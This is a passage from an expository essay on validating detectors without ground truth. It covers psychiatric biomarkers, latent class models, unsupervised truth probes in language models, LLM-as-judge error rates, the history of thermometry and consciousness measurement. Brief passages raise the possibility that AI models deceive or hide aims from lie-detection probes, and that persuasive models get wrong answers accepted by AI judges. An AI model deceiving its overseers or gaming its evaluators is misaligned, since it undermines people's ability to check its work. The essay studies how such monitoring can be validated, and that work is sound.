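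Current brain scans don't come close to this limit. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning–Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder* (2024), Nils Winter and colleagues used data from 1,801 people, about half of whom had depression according to a structured interview. They trained roughly four million models on brain structure, brain activity, nerve-fibre connections and genetic risk. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 62%, where guessing would give about 50%.

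Mistaken diagnoses are unlikely to explain most of the gap between 62% and 90%. The study also used healthy controls, and telling depressed patients from healthy people is easier than distinguishing depression from other illnesses, as doctors need to do. The gap might exist because the scans miss whatever goes wrong in depression, or because the diagnosis covers many different conditions. The DSM requires five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, which allows 227 combinations. Two patients with the same diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. A biomarker could identify one of those conditions accurately and still fail as a test for depression as the DSM defines it. Researchers who score it against the DSM diagnosis would then discard it.

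### Redrawing the categories

Several groups have tried to get past the limit by dropping the DSM's categories. The US National Institute of Mental Health began the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) around 2010. Researchers choose a function, such as the response to threat or to reward, and study it across people with different diagnoses and with none, using anything from genes to behaviour. This removes diagnostic labels from the research, but researchers still have to show that a test of reward learning measures reward learning, and that the result matters to patients. They therefore have to solve the validation problem separately for each function.

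A consortium of psychologists and psychiatrists develops the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) by studying which symptoms occur together in large groups of people and arranging them into narrow and broad dimensions. For example, a broad "internalizing" dimension covers much of depression and anxiety. People get scores instead of yes-or-no diagnoses, which avoids arbitrary cut-offs and usually makes the results more reliable. However, the data come mostly from questionnaires and interviews, and a shared method can easily make different traits look alike, as the trait-method grid shows. Symptoms may also occur together because one causes another, as when bad sleep leads to low mood.

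A third project, the Bipolar-Schizophrenia Network on Intermediate Phenotypes (B-SNIP), comes closest to the example of paresis. In 2016 Brett Clementz and colleagues reported the results of tests of thinking, eye movements and brain waves in patients with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder with psychosis. Software sorted the patients into three "biotypes" without using their diagnoses. Each biotype included patients from all three diagnostic groups.

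Since the software formed the groups from these tests, large differences between the groups on the same tests don't validate them. Such software can also divide patients who vary smoothly into separate groups. Clementz and colleagues therefore compared the biotypes on measures they had held back, including brain volume and the test results of the patients' relatives, and found that the biotypes differed more clearly than the diagnoses did. This is good evidence that the biotypes capture some biology that the diagnoses miss. It doesn't show that there are three diseases, or that patients would do better if doctors prescribed by biotype.

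The APA now plans to bring some of this work into its own manual. In January 2026 it published five papers on the manual's future, according to its *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026). WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* reports that the next edition will be a "living document" online. The "S" in DSM will stand for "scientific" instead of "statistical", according to Psychiatric Times' *New Name, New Path for Psychiatry* (2026). Under the plans, diagnosis would also include biological factors, dimensions of symptoms, daily functioning and social circumstances.

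One of the papers, *The Future of DSM* (2026), by Cuthbert, Ajilore and colleagues, is about biomarkers. Bruce Cuthbert led RDoC, and his co-author Carol Tamminga helped lead B-SNIP. According to a March 2026 article in Psychiatric Times, the candidate biomarkers under discussion include the psychosis biotypes, genetic risk scores, subtypes of depression with inflammation, and patterns of brain activity in depression.

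How researchers test these candidates will matter more than which ones they choose. If they test how well a biotype predicts a DSM diagnosis, errors in the diagnosis will again limit the accuracy they can measure. If they instead randomly assign treatments within each biotype and find that a drug helps one group much more than another, that would be evidence for the biotypes even if the diagnosis were wrong.

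### Disorders as practical categories

Some psychiatrists and philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a true boundary around most disorders. Robert Kendell and Assen Jablensky argued in 2003 that a diagnosis is valid only if it marks a natural break between patients and other people or its patients share a distinct underlying mechanism. Few psychiatric diagnoses have met either condition. Those that meet neither can still be useful if doctors can use them to predict what is likely to happen to a patient and what might help. The philosopher Peter Zachar calls such categories practical kinds, in contrast to natural kinds, which exist regardless of anyone's purposes.

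Until 1973 the DSM listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. Even if clinicians had agreed perfectly on which patients were gay, their agreement would not have shown that being gay was an illness. The APA changed its position partly because of evidence that many gay people were healthy and content, but also because it reconsidered what should count as a disorder, a question that accurate detection of a condition can't settle.

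Researchers who take the practical view can still check whether a diagnosis predicts employment after two years, or benefit from a drug, better than a list of the patient's symptoms does. They can observe these outcomes, so they don't need a validated detector of the disorder. But they must choose outcomes that the diagnosis itself doesn't influence. Readmission to hospital is a poor choice if doctors admit people more readily once their records mention schizophrenia. Employment may be affected too, if employers learn of the diagnosis and treat the applicant differently.

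Critics worry that psychiatrists who expect no hidden cause will stop looking for one. In 1850, general paresis would also have looked like a practical category, since it told doctors little except to expect dementia and an early death. Defenders can reply that their view allows research into causes, and that doctors can replace a practical category whenever a better one appears. That reply works for a diagnosis such as depression, which may cover many conditions, but it is less satisfying for a patient whose hallucinations come from antibodies. An interview can miss the antibodies, which are present however a committee defines the diagnosis.

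## Estimating error rates from agreement between detectors

Two psychiatrists who agree may be making the same mistake, so kappa can't show how often either is right. With three or more detectors, statisticians can sometimes estimate each one's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without any labelled cases. They usually have to assume conditional independence, which means that the detectors' errors are unrelated among cases with the same true state.

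### Three detectors and no labels

Suppose three detectors each give a yes-or-no verdict on the same large set of cases, half of which are positive. Each detector errs equally often on positive and negative cases, and the detectors' errors are independent of one another. Their accuracies, which are unknown, are 90%, 80% and 70%.

The first two detectors agree on 74% of cases, because both are right on 72% (0.9 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 2% (0.1 × 0.2). The first and third agree on 66% of cases, and the second and third on 62%. Researchers can count these agreements without knowing the truth about any case.

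To work back to the accuracies, let *a* = 2 × accuracy − 1, so that a coin toss has an *a* of 0 and a perfect detector has an *a* of 1. For any pair, 2 × agreement − 1 equals the product of the two values of *a*:

a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.32, a₂a₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.64, so a₁ is 0.8 and the first detector's accuracy is 90%. Dividing the first two products by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the other detectors, so their accuracies are 80% and 70%.

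However, a₁ could also be −0.8, which would make the other two −0.6 and −0.4. Detectors with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often as these do. To choose between the two solutions, we need one outside fact, such as that the first detector does better than chance. That is usually safe to assume, but several of the lie-detecting probes described earlier ranked true and false answers backwards on some tests.

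### Counting unknowns

Real detectors often miss positive cases more often than they raise false alarms, or the reverse, and the prevalence is usually unknown. The latent class model allows for both. It treats the true state as a hidden ("latent") class and estimates the prevalence ρ along with each detector's sensitivity φ and false-alarm rate ψ. For three detectors, the equations have these forms:

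share flagged by detector 1 = ρφ₁ + (1 − ρ)ψ₁

share flagged by detectors 1 and 2 = ρφ₁φ₂ + (1 − ρ)ψ₁ψ₂

share flagged by all three = ρφ₁φ₂φ₃ + (1 − ρ)ψ₁ψ₂ψ₃

Multiplying the sensitivities together is correct only if the errors are independent. Three equations for single detectors, three for pairs and one for all three together make seven equations for seven unknowns, which are the prevalence, three sensitivities and three false-alarm rates. The data also supply seven independent frequencies, because three detectors can produce eight patterns of verdicts and the eight frequencies must sum to one.

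Pepe and Janes (2005) solved these equations in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, so anyone can calculate the estimates with a hand calculator. Much as in the example above, their formula for sensitivity multiplies the detector's associations with the other two detectors, then divides the product by the association between those two.

For larger problems, researchers often use a procedure that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for human raters:

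1. Guess which cases are positive, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as labels and calculate each rater's error rates.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each case is positive, giving more weight to the more reliable raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Results from two detectors in one population aren't enough to estimate their error rates, because they give only three free frequencies for five unknowns. For example, 43 of the brain-injured patients in the study by Bodien and colleagues followed commands on both the bedside examination and the brain tests, 69 only at the bedside, 60 only on the brain tests and 181 on neither. At least two explanations fit all four counts exactly. If the bedside examination is always right, 32% of these patients can follow commands. If neither test gives false positives and their misses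 are independent, 76% can.

A second population can take the place of a third detector. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, pointed out that if both detectors have the same error rates in both populations, the second population adds three frequencies but only one unknown, its own prevalence. This gives six frequencies and six unknowns. The two prevalences must also differ, or the second population adds no new information.

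Assuming equal error rates is a strong assumption. The brain tests for command following violate it because they are far more sensitive in healthy volunteers than in patients. A Hui–Walter analysis that combined the two groups would therefore give misleading results.

### Two skin tests for tuberculosis

Hui and Walter tried their method on the Mantoux and Tine tests, two tests for tuberculosis. One population was 555 people from a school district in the southern United States, and the other was 1,322 people from a study at a Missouri sanatorium. The method estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and it also estimated the error rates in the first two rows below. The last row comes from 362 patients in whom doctors had confirmed tuberculosis by growing the bacteria.

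| | Mantoux | Tine |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, estimated without labels | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Miss rate, estimated without labels | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Miss rate in confirmed patients | 3.0% | 3.3% |

The estimated miss rates are very close to those in patients confirmed by bacterial culture. This is evidence for the method, since the cultures didn't depend on either skin test and could have contradicted the estimates. But the confirmed patients came from the same sanatorium study, and they can't be used to check the false-alarm rates.

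Hui and Walter say that independence is a reasonable assumption for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But the Mantoux and Tine tests are closely related, since both introduce a bacterial extract into the skin of the arm, and doctors look for a hard swelling two days later. A healthy person with an old infection may react to both tests, and the model would then tend to count both reactions as correct. The estimates may therefore describe how well the tests detect sensitivity to the extract rather than the disease.

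### When every detector tracks the same confound

A simple example shows how wrong the calculation can be. Suppose three detectors all respond to a confound instead of the hidden property. Each detects the confound with 95% accuracy, and their errors about it are independent. In a balanced set of cases, the confound matches the property 80% of the time.

A detector gets the property right if it reads the confound correctly and the confound matches the property (0.95 × 0.8), or if it misreads a confound that doesn't match (0.05 × 0.2). Its true accuracy is therefore 77%. Each pair of detectors agrees on 90.5% of cases (0.95² + 0.05²). The product of each pair's *a* values is then 0.81, so every *a* is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 95%.

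The model fits these data perfectly, and it would still fit if researchers added ten more detectors of the same confound. It would also predict that a majority vote of the three is 99% accurate, when the true accuracy is about 80%. The estimates are correct for the confound, but the verdicts don't show whether the confound and the property are different. The method is therefore circular as a check on what the detectors measure. For example, three probes meant to detect lies could easily pass it even if they all responded to disobedience.

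Errors that only some of the detectors share can also make an independent detector look worse than it is. Suppose three detectors are each 80% accurate, but the second is a copy of the first. The copies always agree, and each agrees with the third detector on 68% of cases. The calculation then gives the copies an accuracy of 100% and the independent detector an accuracy of 68%.

Pepe and Janes found a similar failure in real data when they applied the model to three hearing tests on 666 subjects. The subjects' true hearing status was known from a gold standard that the model did not use.

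| | Estimated without labels | Measured against the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1: sensitivity, specificity | 84%, 87% | 66%, 60% |
| Test 2: sensitivity, specificity | 76%, 87% | 63%, 64% |
| Test 3: sensitivity, specificity | 90%, 69% | 75%, 46% |
| Prevalence of hearing impairment | 54% | 42% |

The model made all three tests look much better than they were. Among people who tested positive on all three, it put the probability of impairment at 99%, but only 63% were impaired. Among those who tested negative on all three, it put the probability at about 1%, but 23% were impaired. Comparison with the gold standard showed that the tests tended to err on the same people. Nobody could have discovered this from the three tests alone, because estimating the seven unknowns takes all seven frequencies, leaving none to check the assumption of independence.

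Pepe and Janes therefore strongly advise against using the method with only three tests. The published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concludes that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails. It also repeats an older objection, that the method gives a test's accuracy for a disease nobody has clinically defined. This objection is especially strong in psychiatry, where a latent class could be real without matching any disorder doctors recognise.

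### What models with dependent errors can repair

Four tests in one population produce 15 free frequencies, and the model that assumes independent errors has nine unknowns. Researchers can use the other six frequencies to estimate correlations between some tests' errors. For two tests that tend to miss the same patients, they replace φ₁φ₂ with φ₁φ₂ + c, where the unknown c measures the dependence. Allowing correlated errors in every pair, with separate terms for positive and negative cases, would add 12 unknowns, which is more than six frequencies can determine, so researchers have to choose which pairs to treat as independent.

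Researchers sometimes have good reasons for choosing which detectors' errors to treat as dependent. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* estimates the accuracy of four tests for a bacterial infection in sheep and goats. Two of the tests measure the same biological process, so the model lets their errors depend on each other. It does the same for the other two tests, but treats the two pairs as independent of each other. Data from extra populations can make it possible to estimate more dependence terms. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* compares two coronavirus tests in three groups of people, which gives nine frequencies for seven unknowns and leaves room for two dependence terms.

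If researchers choose the wrong pattern of dependence, the estimates can still be biased. Albert and Dodd (2004) showed this in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, and found that with few tests, researchers may not be able to tell from goodness of fit which pattern is right. The review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cites two studies in which models with different patterns each fitted the data well but gave different sensitivities and specificities.

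The confound example has the same problem in an extreme form. A model in which the detectors are 95% accurate and make independent errors predicts exactly the same verdicts as one in which they are 77% accurate and make strongly dependent errors. To choose between the models, researchers need to know something about how the detectors work, as anaesthetists do with the isolated forearm technique.

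Many researchers don't examine the independence assumption. *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014) reviewed 64 studies and found that most assumed independence. More than a quarter reported nothing that would let a reader check the model's assumptions or performance.

According to a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd later found that if researchers have a gold standard for even a small percentage of cases, the estimates hardly depend on which pattern of dependence they assume. This is useful when the gold standard is merely expensive, because doctors can apply it to a random sample. It is less useful for unresponsive patients, because doctors can't learn their true state even for a sample.

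### Searching for truth inside a language model

In 2022 researchers tried a related idea on language models. Instead of comparing several detectors, they looked for a probe whose verdicts were consistent with one another. The usual supervised probes need examples that someone has labelled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to do without labels, partly because future models may know things that people can't check. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

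1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for each version.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Find weights that turn the activations into two probabilities, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, and that make the following loss as small as possible on average.

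loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 to everything. The second term prevents this by pushing one of the probabilities toward 0. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten sets of questions on topics such as film reviews and common sense. Over five models, its average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. When they put a series of absurd answers before each question, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. The unusual prompt may have caused this drop, since they found similar results when the preceding answers were correct. The experiment therefore doesn't establish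 that the model still represented the truth while imitating falsehoods, as they had hoped to show.

The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", the same ambiguity as in the three-detector example. Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the higher accuracy, so CCS couldn't score below 50%. They also suggested a way to resolve this without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one must be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" makes a false statement, so the side where the probe puts it must be the false side.

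### Other features that pass the consistency test

CCS depends on the claim that few features of a model's activations other than truth are consistent in this way. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested this claim with simple sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On LLaMA 30B, the probes had very low losses but accuracies of only 50% to 57%. At one layer, the probes gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, although only about half of each kind were true. The probes had mostly learned to detect negation, even though subtracting each group's average activations should have prevented this.

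Levinstein and Herrmann expected that a better way of preparing the activations might fix this fault. Their more serious objection is that consistency can't single out truth. The probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1. Testing more of the laws of probability would eliminate some alternatives to truth, but many would remain.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a stronger result in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. A probe can achieve the best possible loss by detecting any yes-or-no feature of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal, whatever the answers are. Such a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, where h is 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The first term of the loss is then [h − h]², which is 0. The second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

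The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the CCS probes learned to distinguish the two words, some with 100% accuracy, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random word with a randomly chosen opinion about the review, which the prompt attributed to an expert named Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. They caution that the probes might only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end of the prompt. A third experiment avoided this problem by describing Alice as someone who always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then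 matched Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics.

The last result is the most worrying for lie detection. A language model has to represent what many people believe to predict what they will write, and each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. Burns had suggested that there might be only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model has to represent the views of political groups, cultures and famous people.

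In defence of CCS, Burns and colleagues showed that a probe trained on one task often works on quite different ones. This makes it unlikely that CCS always finds a quirk of one dataset. But a probe that tracks what most people believe would also transfer to other tasks, at least when the questions are easy.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with a much simpler method, which finds the direction in which the activations of the paired answers differ most and ignores consistency. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. This suggests that both find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, and that in the original experiments this feature often happened to be truth. Their agreement therefore doesn't provide independent support for either method.

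Later researchers tried to fix the method by removing distracting features before training the probe. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) acknowledges that the most prominent remaining feature may not represent the model's knowledge.

### Judging AI judges without labels

Developers now often use one language model to judge another's answers, and they need to know how often the judge is wrong. Some run the same judge several times on each answer and count the votes. Walter (2021), in *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy*, showed that three results per person can be enough for a latent class model, even if all three come from the same test. This works only if an error on one run doesn't make an error on the next more likely, and language models often repeat their mistakes.

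*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations between repeated judgments of the same item for every model and prompt it tested. Under the usual formula, n judgments with a correlation of r provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, ten judgments are equivalent to about 1.2. A latent class model that ignored the correlation gave biased, overconfident estimates, so the researchers added a parameter for it. This should make the uncertainty estimates more realistic, but repeating a question can't expose a mistake that the judge makes every time.

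Panels of different judges have the same weakness if the judges share a bias. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) compares ways to tell which of a panel's verdicts are reliable. One is based on how much the judges disagree, so it treats a unanimous panel as just as certain when it is wrong as when it is right. Another uses the Dawid–Skene model, which assumes that the judges' errors are independent, and uses the majority vote to decide which of the model's two hidden classes to call "correct".

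Even without assuming independence, we can use disagreements between detectors to rule out some combinations of error rates. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this idea to build an alarm. Suppose that two judges mark 100 answers as right or wrong and disagree on 30. One of them must be wrong each time, so they make at least 30 errors between them, and at least one judge is no more than 85% accurate. If the user requires both judges to be at least 90% accurate, the alarm sounds. It doesn't show which judge is at fault, but it can't be a false alarm as long as each answer is either right or wrong.

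The paper's demonstration is less convincing. GPT-4 and a panel of people each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the first answer, the second or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that no possible answer key would make both of them right more than half the time on each of the three grades. But the panel's own grades would do so. With those as the key, the panel would always be right, and GPT-4 would be right on 3 of the 4 pairs graded for the first answer, 10 of the 18 graded for the second and all 3 ties. The alarm should not have gone off. The fault is in the example, and the logic is still sound for the two judges above.

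An alarm of this kind works only when judges disagree. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) points out that when judges agree completely, no possible evaluation of them can be ruled out. The three detectors that tracked a confound disagreed so rarely that an alarm set to require 90% accuracy would not have sounded, although their true accuracy was 77%.

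Other researchers accept that they need some labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats human judgments as the truth and points out that a judge's raw scores are biased. For example, if a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, a model that is right 30% of the time will score 41%. Researchers can calculate the true figure from this score if they know the judge's error rates from a labelled sample.

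*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns against applying those error rates to another AI system, because they can depend on what the judge reads. Suppose a second model is also right 30% of the time, but writes so persuasively that the judge accepts 40% of its wrong answers. Its raw score is 55%, and correcting this with the old error rates gives 50%, still far above the true 30%. The paper recommends auditing a random sample of each system's work, and reporting a range of possible values where the labelled cases don't cover the system under test.

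People or proof checkers can carry out such an audit for mathematics or programming, but auditing a model's denial that it has a hidden aim would itself require a validated detector of hidden aims.

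## Correcting detectors and theories by turns

Before physicists had a validated thermometer, they judged temperature by touch. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they developed reliable instruments through a process he calls epistemic iteration. Researchers use methods they know to be imperfect to build better ones, then use the better ones to correct their original judgements. Some consciousness researchers hope to validate their detectors in the same way.

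### From hands to thermometers

Touch is good enough to tell boiling water from ice, but two hands can give contradictory readings. If someone holds one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then puts both into a lukewarm bucket, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. Water can't have two temperatures at once, so we can tell without a thermometer that at least one sensation is wrong.

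The first instruments for detecting temperature, called thermoscopes, had a fluid that rose and fell but no numbered scale. Researchers trusted them because the fluid generally rose when things felt hotter, and because a thermoscope gave a single reading for a bucket of lukewarm water that felt warm to one hand and cool to the other.

To put numbers on the scale, they needed events that always happen at the same temperature. They hoped to use the boiling of water, but it turned out to be less regular than expected. According to NYU lecture slides on Chang's book, Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported in 1812 that water boiled at 101.232°C, and in 1842 François Marcet heated water past 105°C in glass vessels that had previously held sulphuric acid. Thermometers could detect this variation even if their numbers were wrong, as long as each gave the same reading whenever the temperature was the same.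 Placing the bulb in the steam above the water gave a much steadier reading.

Makers then divided the space between freezing and boiling into equal parts, which is correct only if the fluid expands evenly as it warms. To check this, they would have had to compare the fluid's volume with its temperature, and that takes a thermometer that someone has already checked. The bad news this time was that different fluids disagreed. Another set of NYU slides gives these readings from Chang's book, in degrees Celsius:

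| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of these fluids can measure temperature correctly. One response was to treat the choice as a convention and pick whichever fluid made the laws of heat simplest. Jean-André De Luc, a Swiss scientist, thought there was a right answer. He mixed hot and cold water in known amounts, calculated the temperature the mixture should have, and found that mercury came closest. But his calculation assumed that the same amount of heat warms water equally at every temperature, and checking that assumption also requires a thermometer.

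In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without relying on a theory of heat. He varied how he built thermometers of one type and checked whether they still agreed. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* reports that mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures. Air thermometers with air at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other.

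The disagreement was strong evidence against mercury, because two thermometers that give different readings for the same bath can't both be right. The agreement among air thermometers was weaker evidence, since they could all have shared the same error. As a third set of slides from NYU points out, Regnault didn't establish that air expands evenly. His comparisons also went only up to about 340°C.

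Air thermometers later passed a test that all of them could have failed together. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular fluid. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* reports that he and James Joule then showed by experiment that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this scale in practice.

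By then people could use thermometers to correct their sense of touch. A deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes. No one had ever compared an instrument with the true temperature. Most problems showed up as contradictory results, which were informative because researchers could assume that a thing has only one temperature at a time.

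### The sceptical argument about reports

In a typical consciousness experiment, a shape flashes on a screen. The participant says whether it was a square or a diamond, then whether they saw it or guessed. Researchers can judge whether people were conscious of the shapes from how well they performed, measured by d′, or from what they reported. The two methods often give different results. Michel reconstructs the argument that nobody can find out which to trust, drawing on the philosophers Elizabeth Irvine, Maja Spener and Eric Schwitzgebel:

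1. To calibrate a method by comparison, researchers need another valid method of detecting the same thing.
2. Researchers hold that introspection, a person's judgement about their own experience, is the only valid method. They don't accept performance as one, because people with blindsight perform above chance on images they say they can't see.
3. They therefore can't calibrate reports by comparison, and preferring one way of collecting them to another is arbitrary.
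4. The alternative is to learn how people produce reports and correct for whatever distorts them.
5. Introspection is too complicated for that. Schwitzgebel calls it "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti".
6. Researchers therefore can't calibrate reports at all.

Irvine adds that researchers trust reports when they match other evidence and ignore them when they don't. If so, researchers might as well use the other evidence alone.

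### Michel's reply

Michel rejects the first premise. Scientists knew that judging temperature by touch often gave wrong answers, but thermoscopes still gained some credibility by agreeing with those judgments in ordinary cases. He thinks performance can give reports some credibility in the same way, because the better people see something, the more likely they are to be conscious of it. Suppose a large picture of a squirrel appears on a blank screen for three seconds at a time, and someone presses a button whenever they see it. Their performance is a good sign that they are conscious of the squirrel, and a better one than how often they blink.

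Calibration by agreement, as he describes it, has three steps:

1. In easy cases like the squirrel, check that people's reports follow their performance. If they do, the reports gain some credibility.
2. Look for cases where performance is probably misleading, such as blindsight. People can usually tell whether they are conscious of something, so their denials are a reason to doubt what performance suggests.
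3. Prefer a way of collecting reports that does as well as performance in the easy cases and better in the doubtful ones.

This also answers Irvine, since reports now correct performance in some cases. Michel thinks only that nothing about consciousness makes this work impossible, not that researchers have completed it. But the argument relies heavily on cases like blindsight. If blindsight patients see dimly and are reluctant to say so, as Ian Phillips believes, performance was already correct and the calibration would make the detector worse.

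Michel's other method is calibration by a model of the procedure. Researchers predict what a detector would show if it worked perfectly and what it would show if some factor distorted it, then check which prediction fits the actual results. Physicists do this with atomic clocks when they calculate how collisions between atoms affect timekeeping.

If someone occasionally presses the wrong button, the errors largely cancel out over hundreds of trials, and some personal habits cancel out across a group. So researchers only have to model the errors that push results in one direction, such as a common tendency to say "unseen" when in doubt. Even these may not matter. For example, if people do a task with and without magnetic stimulation of the brain, a bias that is equal in both conditions can't explain a difference between them.

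Michel's example is a 2010 study in which Stephen Fleming and Raymond Dolan examined a method that uses bets instead of reports. Participants judged whether a briefly shown string of letters was a word, then bet either £5 or 50p that they were right. A high bet should mean they saw the letters well, but people who hate losing money might bet low even when fairly confident. Fleming and Dolan calculated how an ideal bettor and a loss-averse one would behave at each level of accuracy, then varied the stakes. The participants behaved much like the loss-averse bettor, and researchers later designed versions of the method that avoid losses.

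The bets could have matched the ideal bettor's, so this was a real test of the method. It shows how well bets reflect people's confidence in their answers, but modelling the bets can't settle whether confidence is a good sign of experience.

### What the Perceptual Awareness Scale measures

Researchers neglected a similar question about the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which measures how conscious people are of an image. Its designers asked participants to make up their own categories, and almost all of them settled on four: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image and a clear image. People are likely to understand categories they chose themselves.

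In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness* (2019), Michel objects that most critics have asked how accurate the scale is while assuming that it measures consciousness. Testing that assumption raises what philosophers call the problem of coordination. Researchers need a theory to link a reading, such as the height of a column of mercury, to the quantity of interest, but they need measurements to test the theory. A person using this scale might be fully conscious of a blurred image, and "almost clear" would then describe the image rather than how conscious they are of it.

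People who choose higher categories on the scale also perform better, but a sharper image could produce both results without any change in the level of consciousness, because it looks clearer and is easier to identify.

How researchers interpret people's ratings affects where they look for consciousness in the brain. Andersen and colleagues found that early activity at the back of the brain predicted the ratings, while later prefrontal activity, around the time of the P3 wave, did not. They concluded that the back of the brain is the more likely source of consciousness. But if the ratings measure clarity, the early activity might only sharpen an image that becomes conscious later. Michel shows that the data fit both accounts, but not that the second is true.

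Michel's objection also applies to his own later argument. Reports may vary with performance in the squirrel task because both depend on the strength of the image. Michel accepts that researchers still have to work out exactly what their procedures detect.

### When theories and tests support each other

We could use a theory of consciousness to decide what a detector should measure. For example, researchers have used the P3 response as a test because global workspace theory predicts such a response when information becomes widely available in the brain. In theory-based validation, evidence for the theory also supports the test.

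Bayne and colleagues raise three problems. Researchers take at least 22 theories seriously, which don't all recommend the same tests. Most theories also describe human adults, and it is often unclear what they imply about anything else. McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, illustrates this with Schwitzgebel's example of a garden snail. Information spreads widely through a snail's nervous system, but workspace theory doesn't specify whether that is enough for a global workspace.

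The third problem is circularity. To test a theory, researchers check its predictions about who is conscious, and in disputed cases they need a detector to do so. If they trust the detector because of the theory, the test partly assumes the theory it is meant to check. The experimenters' regress in physics has much the same structure. Researchers can avoid the circularity by testing theories only on agreed cases, but then they have no independent support for extending a theory to the disputed ones.

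McKilliam expects this to drive researchers further apart. Each theory describes something real, such as sharing information or monitoring one's own mental states, so each can keep producing successful research. When it is unclear whether a patient or an animal is conscious, supporters of each theory can reasonably use their own theory to interpret the result. McKilliam warns that even if a later generation agreed on one theory, this might be because its members had the same training and went to the same conferences.

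Combining theories avoids having to choose one. Chandaria and colleagues (2026) sort theories by the level of description they treat as critical: behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the whole organism, or the organism in its environment. Users assign a probability to each level, and the model combines these probabilities with evidence about the system. This makes disagreements much easier to locate. But a user who gets a surprising result must still decide whether to change the probabilities or their interpretation of the evidence, and for AI systems there are no agreed cases to guide that choice.

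Judging a test by intuition instead of theory can also be circular. Some researchers test whether an animal will put up with something unpleasant for a reward, and treat a flexible trade-off as a sign of consciousness. In *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, Negro and Mudrik describe Irvine's objection that the roundworm *C. elegans* passes this test but is too simple to be conscious. That may be right, but if researchers reject every test that contradicts their intuitions, testing can't change their minds. Negro and Mudrik suggest relying on intuition only in obvious cases, such as healthy adults, who are conscious, and shoes, which aren't.

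### The iterative natural kind strategy

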